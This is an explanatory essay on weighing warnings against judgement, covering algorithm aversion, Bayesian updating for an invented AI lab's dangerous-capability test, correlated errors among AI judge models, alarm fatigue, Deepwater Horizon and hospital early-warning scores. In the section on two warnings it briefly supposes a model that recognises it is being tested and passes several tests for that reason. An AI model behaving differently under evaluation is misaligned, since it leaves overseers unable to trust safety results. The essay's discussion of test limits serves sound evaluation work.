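AI advice helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a demanding comparison, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that the problem is getting worse, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the two estimates come from almost entirely different studies.

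The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, in two of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

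The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong about it. If so, the people who are least skilled at a task have the least reason to override an instrument and are also the worst at choosing when to do it. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the hiring study.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether showing people the AI's reasons helps. The earlier one found no significant difference, while in the later one explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The later analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments. For the later analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may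 contain undetected errors.

### Why people drop a good formula

People do not always judge a formula by its record. In a series of experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, and then all participants chose whether their own rewards would depend on its future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. *Algorithm Aversion* reports that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after both make the same mistake.

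Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In six experiments, people gave more weight to identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included estimating something about a picture and forecasting which songs would be popular.

The findings can be reconciled. Logg and colleagues point out that the earlier result concerns people who have just seen an algorithm make mistakes, while theirs concerns how people respond to algorithmic advice more generally. The effect they found also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when people had forecasting expertise. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

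Other studies suggest that people's preferences depend on what they know. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that seemed to show patients always wanting a human, and found that patients preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned more about it, but many others did not.

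Someone deciding whether to override an instrument usually has a rival opinion, often has expertise, and may remember the last time the instrument was wrong. In these experiments, all three made people less willing to follow an algorithm. A remembered mistake is a good reason to drop an instrument if it reveals a fault that will recur, as the zeros in Allegheny County did. If it was the kind of mistake any forecaster makes, it is more useful to compare how often the instrument has been wrong with how often the person would have been.

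One remedy is to let people adjust a forecast within narrow limits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst's group, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly. Keeping the adjustments small also limits the damage a mistaken exception can do.

### When intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein's work showed that experts' intuitions can be remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but concluded that they had been studying different situations.

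Klein had studied fire commanders, who often thought of only one plan, checked it by imagining how it would play out, and acted. He and his colleagues also learned from nurses in newborn intensive care units, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but careful interviews identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

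Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each one and could predict how well they would do. The feeling persisted even after he learned from the training school's results that the assessments were almost worthless.

Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- *The environment is regular.* There must be signs that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert can't name them. Some uncertainty is fine. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good players still learn which bets are favourable.
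- *The expert has had a chance to learn.* This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Babies with infections show early signs, and the nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. Long-range political forecasting lacks comparable signs. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task itself is impossible.

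Frequent feedback can still mislead. In one story, an early 20th-century doctor seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

Feeling certain is no substitute for these conditions, because right and wrong intuitions feel alike. A general reputation for expertise is no substitute either, since most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts but poor at sensing fraud, and can easily become overconfident about the second task because of skill at the first.

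### Applying the conditions to catastrophic AI risk

Judgements about whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe meet both conditions poorly. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes from which to learn the early signs, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that matter. Feedback is also poor, because if a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been safe, the safeguards may have worked, or the company may have been lucky. Staff who see many uneventful releases will probably become more relaxed whichever explanation is true.

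Precautions can make the feedback worse. If worried staff persuade a company to add protections and no disaster follows, their worry may look unfounded even if the protections prevented one.

A strong feeling that a model is safe or dangerous is therefore weak evidence. Years of work with AI do not change this by themselves. An engineer who uses a model every day gets quick feedback on whether it can fix a piece of software, and may become good at predicting that. The same engineer may feel just as sure when predicting catastrophes, despite having had no practice at it.

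A formula would not necessarily judge the risk of AI catastrophe better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs: the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change and make it obsolete. In the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, researchers could compare predictions with what later happened to patients, students and workers. A formula for AI catastrophe would have no such record. Someone would have to choose its weights by judgement, and the formula would apply that judgement consistently whether or not it was sound.

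Smaller incidents may help, as near misses help airlines, but only if small failures have similar causes to catastrophic ones. For now, whether they do is largely a matter of judgement.

Comparing people with instruments is more useful for narrower questions. Testers can check today whether a model can complete a particular dangerous task, and they can compare staff predictions with the result. There is no comparable record for whether that ability would lead to a catastrophe. A company that combines the two questions in a single risk estimate may trust its answer to the second more than the evidence supports.

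Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, a technique Klein developed. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. For a model release, this would draw on the staff's intuitions without requiring anyone to trust their overall sense of whether the model is safe. The team can then investigate each reason on the list.

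## How much should one warning change a decision?

One warning should change a decision if it raises the probability of the hazard above the threshold at which a precaution is worth taking. The probability and the threshold each take one short calculation. The same arithmetic works for intuition, so a decision maker can also use it to decide how much weight to give colleagues who feel that the warning is wrong.

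In this made-up example, an AI lab tests each new model for a dangerous capability. About 2% of similar models have it, and this base rate is the prior, the probability the lab starts with before testing. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When the lab acts on a warning, it delays the release by four weeks to add safeguards. The test has just flagged the new model.

### How likely is the danger after a warning?

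Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones. Only 16 of the 114 warnings would be correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14%.

That is far below 80% because the hazard is rare. People who estimate such probabilities in their heads tend to guess too high. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz et al., 2024) discusses a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test.

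The general method starts from Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* sets out in full. For the flagged model it reads as follows, where the upright bar means "given":

P(dangerous | warning) = P(dangerous) × P(warning | dangerous) ÷ P(warning)

The same equation holds with "safe" in place of "dangerous". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(warning) and leaves a simpler rule:

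posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 10% = 8, so the odds after the warning are 8 to 49. That is a probability of 8 ÷ 57, or 14%, as before.

A high catch rate makes a warning informative only if the false-alarm rate is lower. A test that flagged 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its warnings would not change the odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur adds that a lab can measure the catch rate only on a reference model known to have the capability being tested for, and that labs often build such models but almost never publish the rate.

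Real tools can do worse than the invented test. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines AI tools that look for made-up references in research papers. If 2% of references are made up, only 4.0% of those GPT-5.1 flags are actually fake, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which catches fewer of the fakes but raises far fewer false alarms.

At a 2% prior, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to be right half the time. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, estimates that the tools US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial have ratios of only about 2 to 6. Rescaling a tool's scores does not help, because it does not change how the tool ranks people.

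### When is a probable false alarm worth acting on?

The warning in the example has an 86% chance of being false. Whether the lab should act anyway depends on how the harm from ignoring a true warning compares with the harm from acting on a false one.

Call the probability of danger p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. If the lab acts, it wastes F whenever the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

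act when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M)

Nixon and colleagues trace this rule in medicine to work that Pauker and Kassirer published almost 50 years ago. Suppose the invented lab considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The action point is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, and the lab should delay the release. The expected loss from delaying is about 3.4 weeks, while the expected loss from doing nothing is equivalent to about 11 weeks of delay.

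The harm from a miss is only the extra harm caused by not acting, not the hazard's total harm. In a cancer example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected cancer causes 95 units of harm and a detected one still causes 15, so a miss adds 80. An unneeded intervention causes 5. The action point is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad. Pollanen uses 50% as a benchmark for courts, where a false alarm can put someone in jail who would have harmed nobody. A four-week delay is much easier to justify on weak evidence than jail is.

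Many sensible precautions turn out to be unnecessary. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. If fleeing burns 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is right at 1%, 99% of escapes will be false alarms. Nesse applies that figure to all the escapes, but the share is smaller when a lion is more likely. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes a similar distinction about tuberculosis treatment in Rwanda, where researchers put the threshold for treatment at a 12% chance of disease. Most patients' chances are well above or well below 12%, so the threshold does not imply that 88% of those treated are free of the disease.

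Combining the two rules also shows how strong a warning has to be to change a decision. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a formula from 1954 that multiplies the odds against the hazard by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. For the invented lab this is 49 × 1/20, or 2.45, so any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.45 should turn a release into a delay.

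The lab can use the same figure to set the test's threshold. It should flag any score that is at least 2.45 times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. The ratio of 8 is an average over all flagged models, and a score just above the threshold is much weaker evidence than one far above it. A lab that knows the score should therefore use it, not just the fact that the model was flagged.

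### When colleagues feel that nothing has changed

Suppose the staff who work with the flagged model every day report that it feels no different from the last one, which was safe. Their report is evidence too, and its strength depends on how much more often they would say this about a safe model than about a dangerous one.

If the staff would say it about 90% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95. The probability of danger falls from 14% to about 13%, and the lab should still delay. The staff will probably turn out to be right, since most flagged models are safe, but they would have been almost as likely to say it about a dangerous one. A pilot's feeling of being level is even weaker evidence, because a pilot in a long, steady turn also feels level, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

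Now suppose the staff would say it about only 20% of dangerous models. The ratio is 0.21 and the probability falls to about 3%. That is below the action point, so the lab should override the warning and release the model.

The break-even figure is 29%. To justify an override, the staff have to sense something wrong with at least 71% of dangerous models while worrying about only 5% of safe ones. That means catching nearly as many dangerous models as the test does, with half its false-alarm rate. The strength of their feeling matters only if they are more confident when they are right.

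### When the test reassures

The absence of a warning has its own likelihood ratio. The test gives no warning for 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, a ratio of 0.22, so getting no warning lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 0.45%.

If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 1.3%. A warning would still raise it to 7.5%, enough to justify the delay. A lab can therefore have good reason to act on a test's warnings even when a clean result from the same test offers little reassurance. With a prior of 10%, a clean result from this weaker test would leave a probability of about 7%, and the lab should still delay.

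Kaur calculates how much a lab learns when a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used test set. The calculation compares a model with a given rate of harmful answers to one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result cuts the odds of having the worse model by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by less than a quarter. At 1 in 100,000, halving the odds would take about 139,000 prompts with no harmful answers. So a long run of clean results can be poor evidence about rare failures even when it is good evidence about common ones.

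### Why two warnings may count as one

A second test that also catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones might flag the model too. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the lab can multiply the odds of danger by 8 again, which raises the probability from 14% to 57%. If the second test uses the same questions and grader, it may only repeat the first result, in which case the probability stays at 14%. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its effect and distorts the estimate.

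The second ratio should come only from models that the first test flagged. Suppose the second test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones, because the same harmless quirk often sets off both tests. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 20%.

The same caution applies to reassuring results and to staff intuition. A model that recognises it is in a test might pass several tests for that one reason. If staff have seen the test result, or read the same transcripts as the grader, their opinion partly repeats the first signal. Their opinion is more useful if they give it before seeing the result.

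Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this overlap among AI models that judge other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they studied ten judges, made by giving each of five models two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was only 0.21, but by the standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

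More accurate judges still shared errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies as between those from one company, so a lab can't assume that a rival's model is an independent check.

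In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how the sentences in each pair were related. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Someone who treated the models as independent and multiplied their nine likelihood ratios would have been nearly certain of answers that were wrong about one time in eleven.

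When a lab does not know how much two signals overlap, it can calculate the result twice, once as if the signals were independent and once as if the second added nothing. If both results fall on the same side of the action point, the overlap does not affect the decision.

### When people dispute the prior or the costs

Nobody can look up the prior for a new kind of AI model, and colleagues may disagree widely about how bad a miss would be. Instead of starting with the costs, Nixon and colleagues suggest using the cost rule in reverse to calculate (1 − p) ÷ p, which is how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting. For example, a patient with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat is at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and they judge that it is not.

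The table applies this to the invented lab's original test for a range of priors.

| Prior | Probability after a warning | Cost ratio needed with no test | Cost ratio needed after a warning | Cost ratio needed after a reassuring reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 199 | 25 | about 900 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 99 | 12 | about 450 |
| 2% | 14% | 49 | 6 | about 220 |
| 5% | 30% | 19 | 2.4 | about 86 |
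| 10% | 47% | 9 | 1.1 | about 41 |

At a 2% prior, colleagues who think a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and those who think it is 40 times as bad should both release an untested model and delay a flagged one, so they don't need to agree on the ratio. Someone who puts the ratio at 500 should delay even after a reassuring reading, and needs a better test or other evidence before agreeing to a release.

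If everyone accepts that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the warning justifies a delay for any prior above about 0.6%. The staff's feeling that nothing has changed hardly affects this threshold if they would say the same of about 90% of dangerous models. The case for overriding the warning depends more on the assumptions. Even if the staff would say nothing had changed for only about 20% of dangerous models, the override is wrong if the prior is above 2.9%, or if the prior is 2% and a miss is more than 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

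The lab may also be able to test again before it decides. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two more action points from Pauker and Kassirer, between which another test is better than acting or doing nothing. The flagged model falls in this range if a second, independent test of the same quality is available. A clean result would lower the probability to 3.5% and allow the release, while a second warning would confirm the delay. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a four-week delay, the second test is worth running as long as it takes less than about six days.

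Swets and colleagues note that a decision maker with several possible responses can set a separate threshold for each. If a miss were only twice as bad as wrongly scrapping the model, the lab would need a probability above one in three to scrap it, so the 14% that justifies a four-week delay would not be enough.

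## Why do people ignore alarms that are right?

People ignore correct alarms for at least four reasons: most earlier alarms were false, earlier risks turned out fine, someone offers a harmless explanation, or stopping is expensive. More than one can apply at once, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, quieter hospital monitors may help a nurse who no longer notices alarms, but they would not have helped the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, who noticed their warning in 2010 and discussed it for more than an hour before carrying on.

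### When most alarms are false

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units' 77 beds produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

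Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm problems against the patients' other signals and records, and judged 88.8% of them false. Even brushing their teeth can set off a patient's alarm for a stopped heart. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% came from episodes too short to need treatment.

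Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms can become less sensitive to all of them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a death at a leading US hospital, where a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

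The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, keeps a database of serious incidents. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, reports that the database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of them fatal, and that hospitals under-report such events. Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Ignored correct alarms do not account for all of these deaths. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also lists alarms that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed among the problems with these devices.

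*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Someone who does this answers about a quarter of the alarms from a system that is right a quarter of the time.

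Matching is a poor strategy for people who can't tell true alarms from false ones, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If they answer only a quarter of the alarms, they will miss about three-quarters of the true ones. They should answer every alarm if a 25% chance of an emergency justifies a response, and none if it doesn't. About 10% of the students took an all-or-nothing approach.

After false alarms, people sometimes respond to later alarms less often or more slowly, which is called the cry-wolf effect, but this does not always happen. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar records from five air traffic control facilities, covering 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore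 true ones or to respond late.

The controllers often acted before the alert came on, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. This may be why false alerts did so little harm. A controller can check an alert by looking at the two aircraft on the radar screen, while a nurse at the other end of a ward has to walk to the patient.

The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, and many alert systems are right much less often. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examines a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong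 only twice.

An outsider can look for the cry-wolf effect in alarm logs. If it is present, staff respond less often or more slowly as the false-alarm rate rises, but still respond promptly to a different alarm that is usually right. They may also silence alarms from a central desk without checking the patient, a habit Drew and colleagues mention.

### When nothing bad has happened yet

People can also disregard a warning because they have taken the same risk before and nothing happened. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed how this can affect choices between gambles in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In their experiment, 100 students chose between two options for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half learned them by clicking two buttons on a screen, each of which drew a random result from one of the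 options. They could click as many times as they liked before choosing.

| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

In all three choices, the students who sampled acted as if the less likely result would hardly ever happen. The first choice is closest to a decision about a warning, because Option A resembles paying for a precaution and Option B resembles taking the risk. Option A was slightly better on average, but most of these students took the risk.

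One reason is that the students sampled little. The median student drew 15 results across the two options. In the second choice, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than expected from its true odds.

Some critics argue that these unlucky samples explain the whole effect, and that people weigh what they have seen reasonably. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the samples explain only part of it. Either way, someone who has dealt with a few dozen warnings has also seen only a small sample.

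According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), one of BP's supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon recalled taking part in about 50 earlier pressure tests of the kind the rig ran on the evening of the blowout, and had never known one to fail. Even if one test in 50 fails, about 36% of people with that much experience will never have seen a failure. His record was a fair reason to expect a pass before the test began, but it could not explain the abnormal reading the crew then got.

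Organisations can learn the same false lesson and build it into their standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers find something that the design does not allow for, investigate it, judge the risk acceptable and go ahead. When nothing terrible happens, they take that as evidence that the problem is tolerable. The next reading may be a little worse, but they compare it with the last one they accepted rather than with the original limit.

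Vaughan emphasised that people can loosen a limit openly, through proper reviews, without feeling they are breaking any rule. New staff may inherit the looser limit and never learn there was a stricter one.

An outsider can recognise normalisation by comparing the limit people use today with the original and asking why it moved. A new test or a better analysis may justify the change, since some original limits are too strict. If the only argument for the change is that earlier breaches did no harm, the organisation is relying on a small sample.

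### When there is a harmless explanation

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean, had drilled the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the crew were preparing to close the well temporarily. Heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. Before replacing much of the mud with lighter seawater, the crew needed to know that the cement at the bottom would keep the well sealed.

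They used a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything leaks in. The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes it as the only pressure test that checks this cement. The crew release the pressure in a pipe that runs down into the well, close the pipe and watch the gauge. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero. At Macondo the crew first used the drill pipe and then a second pipe, the kill line. The chief counsel gives these readings, in pounds per square inch:

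| Time | What the crew did | Pressure in the drill pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Released the pressure | Fell to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Released it again, after tightening a leaking seal | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
| 5:53 p.m. | Released it through the kill line | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |
| From about 7:15 p.m. | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes and saw no flow | Stayed at 1,400 |

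The crew had a reasonable explanation for the first rise in pressure. Fluid was leaking down past a rubber seal around the drill pipe, and they could see its level falling. They tightened the seal and topped up the fluid, and the level held. If the leak had been the whole problem, the pressure should have stayed at zero after that, but it rose again.

According to BP's witnesses, Transocean's supervisor on the rig floor then proposed an explanation later called the bladder effect. He said heavy fluid above the seal was pressing on the rubber, which passed the pressure on to the fluid below. He told BP's two well site leaders, who had the final say on the test, that "this happens all the time". The driller agreed. A BP trainee asked about the idea and accepted the answer, and both well site leaders accepted it too. Transocean disputes this account, and its supervisor and driller died in the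 explosion that followed.

Every industry expert the chief counsel's team spoke to said the bladder effect does not exist. The crew could have tested the idea without an expert. Any pressure from the fluid above would have disappeared once the crew released it, yet the gauge climbed back to 1,400.

One of the well site leaders was uneasy enough to keep talking about the 1,400 reading, and he later said the crew found this funny. But he accepted the kill line's reading of zero. The two pipes led into the same well, so their pressures should have matched.

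Something had probably blocked the kill line, perhaps a thick fluid the crew had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater. A blockage could produce a zero reading in a leaking well, but investigators have found no harmless cause for a reading of 1,400 in a sealed one. Together, the readings indicated a leak. The crew could have flushed out the fluid and started again, which would have taken time but given them a kill-line reading they could trust.

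About an hour after the test, a well site leader told a BP engineer in Houston that there had been a problem but the crew had resolved it. The engineer later told BP's investigators he had replied that a properly set-up test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. One expert estimated that oil and gas took another 36 minutes to enter the pipe leading up to the rig, so there was still time to close the well. Nobody did, and the blowout killed 11 people.

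The Chemical Safety Board attributes the crew's decision to confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The crew had regained control of the well several times before. Colleagues had praised the cement job, and the well had passed a different pressure test that morning, although that test could not check the cement at the bottom. The man who reportedly offered the explanation was widely respected.

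An outsider can recognise this kind of reasoning when people examine one kind of reading more critically than the other. The crew looked for a reason to discount the reading of 1,400 but accepted the reading of zero without question. It is also a bad sign if nobody can say what they would expect to see if the explanation were wrong.

A harmless explanation is sometimes correct, so it is worth testing. If AI developers think a flaw in a test caused a worrying score, for instance, they can fix the flaw and run the test again. If the score stays high, the flaw was not the main cause.

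### When stopping is expensive

People who stop a job see the delay immediately, but they may never see the accident they prevented. If the Macondo crew had stopped and repaired the cement, the company's records would have shown only a delay and an intact well.

The evidence that cost influenced the crew is circumstantial. The Chemical Safety Board notes that people accept a doubtful explanation more readily when a lot is at stake and the alternative is costly, but this is a general finding about confirmation bias. A subsea supervisor told investigators that once the final steel lining is cemented in place, "You are thinking ahead to your next job." BP had certainly been trying to save money earlier in the operation. The thick fluid that may have blocked the kill line was leftover material, which BP pumped through the well to avoid shipping it ashore as hazardous waste.

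Even a small effort can matter if it is needed often enough. Some hospital alarms sound until someone silences them. A nurse can stop the noise at once by silencing the alarm without checking the patient. Checking takes longer, and the patient is usually fine.

The losses from stopping can also be a good reason to carry on, if they outweigh the expected harm. But people feel those losses more strongly than the harm they might prevent, especially when the harm would fall on someone else. An outsider can detect this bias by comparing a team's responses to similar warnings when responding would mean larger or smaller losses. If the team investigates warnings early in a project but explains them away near a deadline, the expected losses are probably affecting how it reads the evidence.

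### Which remedies have been tested?

Fewer alarms should reduce alarm fatigue, but raising the trigger points would also silence some true alarms. Drew and colleagues suggest more selective changes. Monitors could compare all seven heart traces they collect, so one poor trace would be less likely to set off an alarm. They could also wait briefly before sounding an alarm for changes that often correct themselves.

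Drew and colleagues propose limiting the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that can last for days, to when the rhythm starts and stops. The hospital they studied had changed this alarm from the manufacturer's silent message to a beep. Their study was observational and did not test whether their proposals would make patients safer.

Another approach is to grade alarms by how likely they are to be right. Suppose a system gives 100 alarms, of which 25 are true. People who match their response rate to its accuracy would answer 25 alarms at random and catch about 6 true ones. If the system could mark 25 of the alarms as likely to be true, and 20 of those were, the same people would answer 20 of the marked alarms and 5 of the rest. They would catch about 16 true ones while still answering only 25 alarms.

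Grading by severity alone does not have this effect. The San Francisco monitors already used different numbers of beeps to signal severity, but *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the least accurate of the six heart-rhythm alarms, which was right only 3.3% of the time, had the second-highest grade. In a mathematical model of blood-pressure alarms, grades based on how far the pressure had fallen helped busy clinicians rescue more patients, though a model is weaker evidence than a trial on a ward.

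Four laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence for showing people the information behind an alarm. False alarms affected people's responses much less when they had access to information about whether each alarm was valid. This worked even when checking took more effort, but it depended on how busy people were with other tasks. The finding fits both the air traffic study and the case of the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could see the records behind a faulty risk score.

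Telling people the odds can counter the effect of a run of good luck, but perhaps not for long. In experiments on repeated choices, people who read about a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback, they tended to prefer the gamble. Both options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but experience quickly outweighed what people had read. The effect of a single briefing about a rare hazard may therefore wear off after a few uneventful weeks, and a team may need to see the odds again each time it decides.

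The Macondo crew had the important readings in front of them but no standard to judge them by, because BP had not told them what pressures to expect or what would count as a failed test. Such a standard would have helped them more than additional information. The Chemical Safety Board concludes that a procedure with an expected pressure and a maximum would have helped them notice, before the test began, that they had not pumped enough seawater to clear the thick fluid.

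## What happened when hospitals set scores beside nurses' judgement?

Scores and staff each catch some patients the other misses, so many hospitals now allow an urgent review when either the score is high or someone is worried about the patient. Unlike the formulas that Meehl compared with clinicians, a ward score can be used alongside judgement, because the nurse who takes the measurements also sees the patient. This arrangement leads to extra reviews, and it works only if somebody responds when a review is requested.

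### Scoring one patient

Patients on ordinary wards often show signs of trouble hours before their heart stops, such as fast breathing or falling blood pressure. An early-warning score adds these signs up. For adults, NHS hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. A nurse makes six observations and notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives the points for each value. Here is how it works for an imaginary woman who had bowel surgery two days ago:

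| Observation | Her value | Normal range (0 points) | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

The college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets a total of 5 or 6 as the key threshold for an urgent response. Under its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse must tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by clinicians trained in acute illness, and repeat the observations at least every hour. If the woman also became confused, her total would rise by 3 points to 9, which would call for a team with critical care skills.

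If a patient's total score is between 1 and 4, a registered nurse decides whether to call anyone. But if any single observation scores 3, the medical team must review the patient.

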